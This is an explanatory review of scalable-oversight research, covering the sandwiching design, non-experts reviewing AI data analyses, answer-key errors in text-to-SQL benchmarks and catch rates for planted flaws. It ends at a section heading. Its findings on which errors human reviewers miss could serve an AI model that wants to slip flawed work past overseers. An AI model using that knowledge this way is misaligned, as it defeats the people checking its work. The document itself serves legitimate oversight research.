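# Data-Analysis Review as a Test of Non-Expert Oversight of More Capable AI

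## The problem of checking work you could not do, and the sandwiching design

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not produce or fully check alone. Reviewing data analyses is a small, common instance of this problem. People who cannot program now ask AI systems questions about their data and have to decide whether to rely on the finished analyses they receive, which typically include a figure, some code and a few paragraphs of explanation. Someone with the right skills can often work out the correct answer separately, so researchers can count how often these users decide well, with and without help. This is much harder to do for the very capable systems that motivate the field.

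The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where it mostly concerned the scarcity of human evaluation. A person can evaluate only a small fraction of what a system does during training, so the system has to learn from those few evaluations, or from substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as aggregate information about its decisions or noisy hints about the right ones. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the evaluator's skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The goal is supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human level.

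Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. In the leading open-source AI projects they examined, code output rose while human review comments per line fell. They also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

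Much of this research aims to produce training signals. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The user of an AI data analysis, here the reviewer, is in that position.

### Why the problem is hard to study

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a "dependency trap". People want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. Experimenters face a similar problem. While experts still outperform a model, they can simply check its work, so techniques meant for stronger systems look, as Bowman and colleagues put it, unnecessary and cumbersome. Once a model outperforms every expert, nobody can grade the supervision, so a method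 that fails may look just like one that works.

Researchers can study this problem by choosing judges who lack knowledge that the experimenters have. Irving and Askell (2019) proposed this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they were planning experiments on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They suggested starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, human experts would play the debaters and a layperson would play the judge. Their requirements for a task included a known true answer, plausible false answers, and at least some facts that the judge could check. They warned that the first two are in tension, since a known true answer keeps the task from being too hard and plausible false answers keep it from being too easy.

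### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) turned a similar idea into a research programme for language models. Her motivating example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra wanted methods that would let people who know less about medicine than the model get the better advice from it.

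Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and then finding out how the weaker group could reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In her first example, expert software engineers fine-tune a coding model (train it further on their demonstrations and feedback) to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code then try to bring the model to the same standard. In another example, the weaker group works on translation between English and French but speaks only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary to help. Cotra expected the weaker group to need some mixture of help: models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, problems split among many people, simpler explanations from the model itself, and better training for the workers.

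She was fairly strict about which projects count. The procedure should not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the domain, and there should be some reason to think the human effort would not grow much if the model were ten or a hundred times larger. The task should also be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple formula or automatic score captures good performance. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is a poor case by this standard because winning and losing already provide an exact training signal.

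Bowman and colleagues gave the design the form that later work cites. It has three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some skill or knowledge, so without assistance they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model doing it.
- The model has most or all of the needed skill but does not reliably apply it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a moderate amount of further training, makes it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable in this sense and still performs poorly when someone simply asks.
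- The experts can judge the work properly. Their supervision marks the upper bound on what anyone could achieve with the model.

The non-experts may do nearly anything with the model: cross-examine it, compare its answers to repeated questions, ask it to criticise its own answers, or retrain it. They may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. In an example that Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra, people without clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

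A sandwiching experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts join only after that, and compare the model's performance with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and run the trial again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because if a model surpassed all experts, no one could tell the non-experts that they had stopped too soon.

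Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design for their trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which they list as a weakness because participants then didn't have to work out when their method was good enough to trust. People using the chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided.

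The design comes down to six criteria:

1. The reviewer cannot do the task reliably.
2. The model has more of the needed skill than the reviewer.
3. Experts or known answers can score the result.
4. No expert helps during the trial.
5. The reviewer uses some procedure to improve the output, the labels or the model.
6. The measure of success is how much of the gap to expert supervision the procedure closes.

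Let *u* be the score that non-experts reach without the procedure, *a* their score with it, and *e* the score under expert supervision. The procedure then closes (*a* − *u*) / (*e* − *u*) of the gap between unaided non-experts and expert supervision. In a hypothetical case where reviewers judged 60% of analyses correctly alone and 75% with help, and expert supervision gave 90%, the help would have closed half the gap. When an answer key replaces the experts, *e* is usually unknown. A perfect score can stand in for it, but experts might not have reached a perfect score, and Bowman and colleagues accept that loss of precision in exchange for a simpler experiment.

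The sandwiching design bars expert help, which excludes a good deal of ordinary practice. A manager who sends a doubtful query to a colleague in the data team is behaving sensibly, but the manager's success is then weak evidence of what non-experts can do alone. The design also requires a procedure, because counting the errors that people miss measures the problem without testing a remedy.

Researchers still use the design with software made for non-experts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied it to people who use ordinary language to ask an AI system to build websites, and used the gap between non-expert and expert supervision as their measure. They distinguish two difficulties, both of which also arise in data analysis. The user may leave out information the system needs, which they call the specification gap, and may be unable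 to check the result, which they call the verification gap.

### What an AI data analysis hands over

A finished analysis has up to six parts, and a person who cannot program can judge some of them much better than others. SQL, in the table below, is the standard language for querying databases.

| Part | What it is | What a non-programmer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The request in ordinary words | Whether it matches what they need to know; whether a word in it has two meanings |
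| Data | The table the system started from | What a row stands for; odd or missing values |
| Code or SQL query | The instructions the computer ran | Little, beyond comments and familiar keywords |
| Intermediate tables | The data after each step | Whether expected rows are there; roughly how many remain |
| Result | A number, table or chart | Whether the size is plausible; whether percentages add up |
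| Written account | The model's description of its steps | Whether those steps suit the question, but not whether the code carried them out |

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) divides this material into data artifacts (the original, intermediate and final tables, with summaries of them) and procedure artifacts (the code, its comments and the written explanation). The data artifacts are easier for someone who can't code to understand, but many assistants have shown less of them than of the procedure artifacts. Gu and colleagues built their own interface for studying reviewers partly because existing tools showed explanations, code and outputs but had no easy way to explore the tables.

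Databases give the reviewer some help, because a query either returns something or fails, and anyone with access can open the intermediate tables, as *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes. But a query that runs may still answer the wrong question, and the same survey argues that checking has to cover the intermediate steps as well as the final output. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who already know SQL, recommends keeping the generated query where a reader can check it. That is sound advice for those users but of limited use to someone who cannot read the query. For a data pipeline, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests a short plain-language file listing the key steps, such as how the system handled missing values.

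Reviewers already rely on plain-language explanations. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that scientists consulted the AI agent's written account of its work on 50 occasions, the code on 31, a built-in AI reviewer on 18 and their own prior knowledge on 14. On 32 occasions they could not tell what the agent had done, what defaults it had used or what state the analysis was in. The researchers did not assess whether the analyses were biologically correct, so the counts do not show whether consulting these sources catches mistakes. Reliance on the written account is somewhat worrying because the model that wrote it may have misread the request.

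Gu and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. An online retailer wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were later returned, as a sign of quality problems. Its table has one row per order, with the date, product identifier, number of units and status (delivered or returned). An analyst filters the table in a spreadsheet to show only returned orders from November. Two rows remain, for two different products, so the answer is 2.

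A colleague uploads the same table to an AI assistant and asks how many items purchased in November were returned to the seller. The assistant answers 5 because it added up the units in the two orders instead of counting the products. In SQL, this would be the difference between `SUM(quantity)`, which gives 5, and `COUNT(DISTINCT sku)`, which gives 2, where `sku` is the column of product identifiers. The colleague reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, and discovers the mistake only when comparing results with the others.

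The three analysts are invented, but the mistake is real. Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis assistant, made this error and others unprompted when Gu and colleagues gave it questions written by data scientists, so it is a natural error. It is also a silent error, because the code runs without a warning and 5 is a believable number of returns.

A reviewer could have found the mistake by reading the Python, or by opening the filtered table and seeing two rows where the answer was 5. Asking what "item" meant before the work began would have prevented it. But the reviewer has to know what the number is for, because the request alone could well mean units, which would make 5 correct. Gu and colleagues therefore gave the participants in their user study a written goal for each analysis alongside the request, and the assistant's answer is wrong given that goal.

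### Data analysis as a test case

Much of data-analysis review suits experiments. The tasks are short enough for researchers to collect many judgements, and a well-chosen question has a right answer that is known or that someone can compute. Wrong answers are often plausible, and a reviewer has at least some facts to check, which meets several of the requirements that Irving and Askell set. Non-experts, such as a shop manager who has never written a query, also lack the relevant skill without any artificial handicap. Bowman and colleagues had to create part of their skill gap with a time limit, giving participants five minutes for questions about a 5,000-word story that they could have understood perfectly well in half an hour.

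Data analysis may be too easy to check to be a good test of oversight, though this is less of a problem for analyses in ordinary use. Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks because an exact score removes much of the difficulty. If a developer can compute the right answer, they can train the model on it directly and do not need a lay reviewer. But the experimenter has an answer key only for the chosen questions. A manager has no such key for their own data, where interpreting the purpose of the question and deciding how to treat missing values require judgement.

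A second, stronger version of the doubt is that anyone who can filter a spreadsheet can get the right answer in the returned-items case without the AI. Such a reviewer fails the first of the six criteria, and catching the mistake shows attention more than an ability to oversee work they could not do themselves. An analysis that joins a dozen tables and ends with a statistical model would avoid this problem, but the experimenter may also struggle to determine the right answer. Whether a task falls between these extremes depends on how well the intended reviewers do on it alone, which experimenters have to measure before testing any help.

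## Setting up a test: the skill levels and the right answer

Before experimenters can score anyone's reviewing, they need to know how much the reviewer, the model and the expert differ in skill, and which analyses are right. Both are fairly hard to establish, and it is easy to assume them without checking.

### Measuring the skill gap

A skill gap is a difference in scores on the same tasks. Job titles are a poor guide to it, since a marketing manager may have studied statistics for years and a software engineer may never have fitted a model. In a careful test, the intended reviewers, the model and the experts therefore each do the same tasks alone, and researchers mark all the work with one rubric.

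*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that came fairly close to this. The trial took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in March and April 2024, and split 986 consultants into two equal groups. One group got ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got training in using Google, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow and similar resources. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

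Totals quoted for the trial differ because they refer to different stages. Of the 986 consultants assigned, 573 began and 487 finished both of their tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. The main results come from the 487. (One table in the paper starts from 983, but its two groups of 493 add up to 986.)

Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** clean and merge two datasets in Python, then find the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period.
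- **Statistics:** find the faults in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, interpret plots of a model's errors, and work out some probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past international football results to build a model, and say how predictable each match was.

BCG's data scientists and a team at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answers wrong by itself. The table shows how far each group fell below the data scientists on average, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of the original gap that ChatGPT closed.

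| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 62% |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 40% |

On coding, the data scientists' average fell within the ChatGPT group's margin of error. On the other two tasks, the consultants were clearly behind the data scientists. A sandwiching experiment needs a ceiling set by experts supervising the model, and the data scientists' score doesn't provide one because they worked without AI.

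The coding result is weaker than it looks. Wiles and colleagues had planned to score the final answer as right or wrong, but only five of the 167 consultants who submitted coding work with ChatGPT got it entirely right, and none of those without ChatGPT did. They therefore scored the share of ten necessary steps that each person completed correctly. This is a reasonable way to measure progress within 90 minutes, but someone who relies on the list of five customers needs the list to be right, and almost no one produced a correct one.

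The statistics task is the closest to reviewing because the consultants had to find faults in AI output. But its score also covers plots and probabilities, so it isn't a catch rate.

The trial measured some skill levels better than others. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, but the rest included people who called themselves competent coders. With ChatGPT, those coders came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. An average over the whole group therefore mixes people who could not do the work alone with some who nearly could. The main results also give no score for ChatGPT working alone on the same rubric, so the trial was designed around a gap between consultant and model that it did not measure.

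After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python and the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better overall than the control group. They had also become worse at judging the tool: for problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. Longer practice might well teach more than a few hours did. But the result shows why experimenters have to measure a reviewer's skill without the tool, because good work produced with a model is poor evidence that the person could have checked it.

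A smaller study from October 2026 shows that self-described expertise can be an unreliable stand-in for performance. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 30 minutes. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Their task, taken from the company's hiring process for data scientists, was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave.

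The instructions told participants that the dataset has no column recording who left, so they had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent invents a label from columns such as after-hours work, then trains a model to predict that label from the same columns. The model's accuracy is 90% or more because it is recovering the rule the agent used to create the label. This mistake, called label leakage, is easy to make and triggers no warning.

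Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their answers to 28 survey questions about experience and confidence. The novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete, but the experts' notebooks were somewhat more valid, earning 59% of the available marks compared with 50%. The experts could also explain their own work much better, scoring 51% on questions about it compared with the novices' 22%.

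Fifteen notebooks contained a trained model, and eleven of those had label leakage that their authors did not notice. The eleven came from four of the six experts who had trained a model and seven of the nine novices. These numbers are too small to show a clear difference between the groups. An experimenter who had relied on the experts for an answer key would have got a flawed one.

The time limit probably hurt the experts, since job applicants had several days for the same assessment. Some experts also delegated heavily to AI, including one who handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work more highly.

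### Where current models stand against experts

Researchers also have to measure the skill gap again for each new model. For database questions, they usually use text-to-SQL benchmarks, which give a system a question in ordinary language and compare the result of its query with that of a reference query. BIRD, one of the most widely used, lists a human score of 92.96%, from data engineers and database students. The best systems now score above 80% on it, according to *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), so people still appear to be ahead. On Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses larger databases and much longer queries, XLANG Lab listed a top score of 90.31% by May 2026. All these figures depend on reference answers that are often wrong.

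In wider data work, how experts compare with AI depends on what the graders look at. *FrontierFinance*, a 2026 benchmark of financial modelling, found that human experts followed the instructions and produced the requested files more faithfully than AI agents did, with formulas that linked up properly. But the experts' forecasts were sometimes simplistic, with growth rates they did not justify. An expert may thus be better than the model at building a spreadsheet without being better at choosing the assumptions.

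*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) estimates where AI systems would rank among 29 human teams on the same data-science problems. Those teams could use any AI tools they liked, so their scores don't show how well an unaided reviewer or an unaided expert would do.

BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's set of bioinformatics problems, includes tasks on which no expert is more capable than the model. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, up to five specialists attempted each problem. Problems that at least one of them solved count as "human-solvable", and the rest as "human-difficult". The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that 76 problems were human-solvable. This standard is generous, because a problem can count as human-solvable even if most specialists would fail it.

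If nobody reliably outperforms the model, the sandwiching design has no upper layer. An expert who disagrees with the model may be wrong, so the experimenter needs a right answer that does not rest on expert judgement. BioMysteryBench gets one by removing metadata, such as which organ a sample came from, from real biological data. The model has to recover the missing fact, which the experimenters have on record. Each question's author also had to supply a notebook proving that the data contains the signal.

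This works well for facts that someone recorded, but much less well for judgements such as how to treat missing values. BioMysteryBench also scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess about the organ counts as much as a sound analysis.

Another option is to pool the judgments of several experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did this for part of its collection of correct and flawed solutions, which covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical questions without seeing the official answer. Neither chose it on 97 questions, which the researchers marked as unreliable and left out of their results. Leaving them out makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the questions that experts find hardest, which most resemble the oversight problem.

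### Planted and natural errors

An experimenter testing reviewers needs wrong analyses, and can either make them or collect them. An experimenter who plants an error knows exactly what is wrong and where. Every reviewer can see the same mistake, and half of them can see a correct version of the same analysis. If reviewers with an AI critique then catch the error more often than those without one, the critique is a likely cause.

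The drawback of planting defects is that the catch rate depends heavily on which ones the experimenter chooses. In the study by Ma and colleagues, after their main task, participants edited a plan and then criticised a finished notebook, both without AI. The two documents addressed a different question, how employees were adopting Copilot. The researchers had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

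| Planted defect | Raised in either document (of 20 people) | Raised in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Drops non-users, who are needed to calculate an adoption rate | 14 | 5 |
| Uses a single measure of adoption | 12 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not seniority levels | 12 | 9 |
| Shows correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| Treats an arbitrary correlation threshold as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
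| Scales a chart so that near-zero correlations look very different | – | 3 |
| Describes a cleaning step that the code does not perform | – | 0 |
| Never states that it found no relationship | – | 0 |

The catch rate would have been 37% if the notebook had contained only the first three defects, and 5% if it had contained only the last three. The participants mostly raised defects they could find by reading the text, and missed those that required comparing a claim with the code or the numbers. Some of the planted defects are also debatable. For example, a bar chart of correlations may be a poor choice, but not every data scientist would call it an error.

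Natural errors avoid the question of whether the experimenter chose realistic mistakes. The label leakage in the main task was Copilot's own default, so its presence in eleven of fifteen notebooks is some evidence of what people hand in when they work with such an agent. But someone has to find natural errors before anyone can count them. Ma and colleagues knew about the leakage in advance because the agent had produced it in their pilot. A mistake that neither the participants nor the graders recognised would not appear in the results. Even a known mistake can be missed. A language model suggested the first scores for the notebooks, and human graders had to correct 15 of the 160, most of them for leakage. Natural errors also go out of date, since the next model may make different ones.

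*FindTheFlaws* contains both kinds, and it shows how heavily researchers select planted errors. For one set, GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the researchers checked each result by hand. They started with 187 solutions and kept 95, and four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer by coincidence. For another set, experts rewrote most of the flawed solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert with internet access. For the programming set, the researchers kept only flawed programs whose bug GPT-4 had failed to detect. Each filter makes the errors harder to catch, or at least harder for GPT-4, so a catch rate on these sets is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch errors in general. Recchia and colleagues accept that their planted flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from those a deceptive model would produce.

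Planted errors are therefore better for comparing two kinds of help, while natural errors are better for estimating how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Taking questions and answers from an existing benchmark, as many experimenters would prefer to do, is risky for database questions. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of 498 distinct questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. An AI agent flagged suspect examples by running test queries against the database, and human SQL experts made the final decision on each.

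One of the faulty examples asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 to 12. The hint equates this with "K-12", and the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A system that correctly leaves kindergarten out could be marked wrong. A school administrator who can't read SQL might rightly reject the reference answer. In another example, the annotator swapped longitude and latitude, so the query searches for weather data at the wrong location.

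Estimates of how often reference answers are wrong vary widely. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and found that 34% had wrong reference answers. Using an automated method, they estimated the rate at 37% for BIRD's whole development set (the part researchers can see) and 27% for the development set of Spider, an older benchmark. They also cite one audit that found errors in only about 7% of BIRD and another that found them in half. Much of this variation comes from different definitions of an error. Jin and Zhu, for instance, count a question as faulty if it is ambiguous, even when the reference query is a sensible reading of it.

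The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025, after a review by doctoral students and industry engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found in their sample. The original set had also gone through independent double annotation and expert review, so human checking is fallible on this material.

These errors change the scores substantially. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 open-source systems, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The errors also make BIRD's human score of 93% hard to interpret. That score comes from a hidden test set that the audits did not cover, but Zhou and colleagues found signs that it has similar problems. If so, people may score 93% partly because they make the same assumptions as the annotators.

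Faulty reference answers can do more damage to a test of reviewers than to a leaderboard. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) graded one system's BIRD answers in two ways. Only the reference results were used in the first, and 54.4% of the answers matched them. In the second, a language model assessed each answer, allowing for faulty references, and judged 82.5% correct.

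If the language model's judgements are correct, a flawless reviewer would reject 17.5% of the answers. The reference key counts 45.6% as wrong, so the reviewer's measured catch rate would be at most 38%, and the experimenter would conclude that a perfect reviewer had missed most of the errors. But the language model may have been too lenient. The study had two people label only ten answers independently, and those came from Spider, so the true share of wrong answers in BIRD could lie anywhere between 17.5% and 45.6%.

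Researchers can repair a faulty answer key in several ways. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) found further wrong BIRD references, including one that returns a card's identification number where the question needs its name, and recommends accepting any of several valid queries. Researchers have also had to correct Spider answers before scoring non-programmers against them. A reviewing experiment may need only a few dozen questions, so checking each one by hand is realistic, unlike for a benchmark of 1,500.

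Models can do some of the checking. Zhou and colleagues propose treating a reference answer as suspect when several AI systems independently agree on a different one. If each of *K* systems is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong and still agree is at most (1 − *p*)^*K*. For four systems that are each right 65% of the time, that is about 1.5%. The researchers' full method also learns which system to trust for each kind of query. On 298 questions with hand-checked labels, it scored 0.92 on F1, which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A simple majority vote of four systems scored 0.89.

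The independence assumption is doubtful, since models share much of their training data and may well misread a question in the same way. This is a particular worry in an experiment that tests whether people can catch a model's mistakes. If other models helped write the answer key, a mistake that all the models share will count as the right answer, and a reviewer who catches it will lose marks. Model agreement is useful for deciding which reference answers an expert should check first, but an expert or a recorded fact should settle what is correct.

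### Rejecting an analysis and naming the error

Even with a correct key, a score based only on accepting and rejecting gives credit for correct decisions made for bad reasons. In the returned-items example from Gu and colleagues, where the assistant counted units instead of products, a reviewer might reject the answer because they suspect some November orders are missing from the table. The decision is right, but the reviewer would send the assistant to look for missing orders, and the next version would probably contain the same mistake.

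Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* largely because most oversight experiments had checked only whether the judge's verdict was right. They worry that a judge may reach the right verdict using rules of thumb that stop working on harder problems. For example, a reviewer might learn that long explanations in a particular test tend to accompany wrong answers. That rule could give a high catch rate with few false alarms and still be useless on the next set of analyses. It would not help reviewers who had to state what is wrong.

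The collection therefore has two tasks: judging whether a solution is correct or flawed, and identifying the flaw, which counts only if it matches an expert's description. Results on the two can differ considerably. In one set, experienced programmers read arguments about whether Python programs worked, and correctly judged whether the argument was right 92% of the time. When the argument was wrong, they identified the same problem as the reference only 60% of the time. For arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the figure fell to 26%.

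AI models show a similar split. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two other leading models of early 2025 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

Only part of this drop is a failure to understand. Two people can describe the same flaw in different words, or pick different flaws in an argument that has several. A language model decided whether the descriptions matched. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the low expert scores partly reflect the difficulty of getting consistent descriptions. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking participants at which step the analysis first goes wrong and why, and by having people check doubtful matches. Ma and colleagues used a strict version of this for their planted defects, crediting a catch only when they could tie it to words the participant had written.

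Asking reviewers to name the error is also fairer when an analysis reaches the right answer through a faulty step, as four of the corrupted solutions did. Accept-or-reject scoring handles these cases poorly, because a reviewer who finds the faulty step loses a mark if the answer key lists the analysis as correct based on its final number.

### Analyses with no single right answer

Everything so far assumes that a right answer exists, but competent analysts disagree on many questions that people try to answer with data. In many-analysts studies, researchers give separate teams the same dataset and hypothesis, then compare their results. A well-known example by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) used data on football referees. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) lists seven such studies and notes that the teams regularly reach conflicting conclusions. The teams control for different variables,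 use different statistical models and clean the data differently, and many of these choices are defensible.

AI analysts also disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* had AI agents repeatedly test one hypothesis on one dataset, varying the underlying model and the wording of the prompt. Each agent received a definition of the quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor removed runs with clear methodological failures. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues used this kind of design, effect sizes and conclusions varied about as much as they do among human teams, although 86% of the reports passed the AI review. Changing the model or the persona in the prompt could also shift the conclusions, even among methodologically sound runs.

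*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated the design of a human study by Menkveld and colleagues and likewise found no convergence on one best solution. The spread of results shrank somewhat when AI reviewers commented on the papers, but apparently because the agents imitated papers held up as examples. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that six models gave differing output even when the same prompt was repeated with identical settings, though the models had no chance to see the results and revise their code.

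Analysts can also agree on the numbers but disagree about what they mean. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared 20 runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with human teams' work on immigration and social policy. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many model specifications as the humans, and both agents' estimates broadly matched the human consensus. The study separates these estimates from the verdict, the rule that turns them into a claim, and concludes that the agents are more vulnerable to bias in the verdict.

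When a question has several defensible analyses, an answer key with one correct number would penalise reviewers for accepting a defensible analysis. The experimenter can narrow the question until only one answer fits, by fixing the quantity, the population and the treatment of missing values. That makes scoring easy, but it removes the judgement calls that a manager would face with their own data. Alternatively, the experimenter can drop the final number from the key and score specific faults that no defensible analysis may contain. Label leakage is one such fault, because no choice of model or variables makes it acceptable to predict a label from the columns that define it.

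Wiles and colleagues took a third route in their football task, where many predictive models were valid. They scored each consultant's answer by its distance from the nearest data scientist's answer. This allows for several good answers without anyone having to list them beforehand. But an answer that is close to a careless data scientist's answer scores as well as one that is close to the best answer.

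## What non-experts catch without help

Any test of help for reviewers needs the score they reach without it, which is *u* in the gap formula. Researchers have rarely measured this score for people who cannot program. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* calls it an open question how people without SQL training check an AI-written query. Virk and Liu (2025) come closest to an answer for broader analyses in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, which reports two small surveys of marketing and sales professionals.

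### Ten marketers and eight flawed analyses

The first survey had ten participants, who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data to make decisions at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science.

Each participant reviewed eight analyses of one table, which covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a hypothetical TV company. The requests were broad, like those managers tend to make. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote code for each request, revised it until it ran without errors, and explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw the explanation but not the code. Virk and Liu had already corrected any explanation that did not match its code, so the survey tested whether people could spot a poor approach rather than a coding error. That makes the task easier than ordinary use, where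 the explanation may also misdescribe the code.

The survey also gave participants good reason to be suspicious, with a highlighted warning on every task that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words and then list any shortcomings, including missing steps. The pay was $8, with a $6 bonus for the three best performers.

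Virk and Liu had identified at least one flaw in every analysis. They sorted the flaws by what a reviewer could use to find them: technical knowledge, marketing knowledge, or only general critical thinking.

| Request | Example of a flaw | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Reports the model's accuracy as a number that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or critical thinking |
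| Adjust the drivers of sales, within reasonable ranges, to maximise sales | Adjusts a competitor's online advertising, which the company does not control | Marketing knowledge |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or critical thinking |
| Explain growth that lasts several weeks | Ignores the delay between marketing and sales | Technical knowledge |
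| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing knowledge |

The number in the first row was a mean squared error of about 134 million, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error, but even that is hard to interpret without knowing average weekly sales. A reader who knows no statistics can still object that they can't judge from the figure whether the model is any good.

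Participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were caught by only one person, and everyone missed some of those that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. Most of the marketers did not object when the AI ignored seasonal effects in explaining sales peaks. They were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions, and nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to its model.

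Some of their criticisms were also mistaken. One manager wanted more of the data to go to testing the model than to training it, when the larger share should go to training. It was reasonable to worry about the size of the test set, though, since a fifth of 27 weeks is only five or six weeks. Others made no specific criticism and praised the general approach. A chief marketing officer complained, fairly, that the analysis included no data or illustration to support its results.

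One of the flaws that everyone missed is weaker evidence against non-expert reviewers than it seems. The AI searched for the best levels of advertising and other drivers of sales only within the ranges in the historical data. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw that people can spot without technical expertise, because a company can obviously spend more on advertising than it has before. But the request asked for "reasonable ranges", and a model fitted to past data is unreliable outside them. A cautious statistician might have made the same choice, and no independent expert checked the list of flaws.

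Another problem is that the list combines the flaws Virk and Liu found with any valid ones that participants raised, so each unusual observation adds a flaw that almost everybody else missed. This partly explains why so many flaws were found by only one person, and it means an overall catch rate would not be meaningful. The paper gives percentages by type of flaw (72.2% technical, 33.3% marketing and 40.7% needing neither, with some overlap) and says they are shares of 79 flaws. Two of the three cannot be shares of 79, but all three fit a total of 54, so it is best not to use them.

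### Clearer steps and alternative methods

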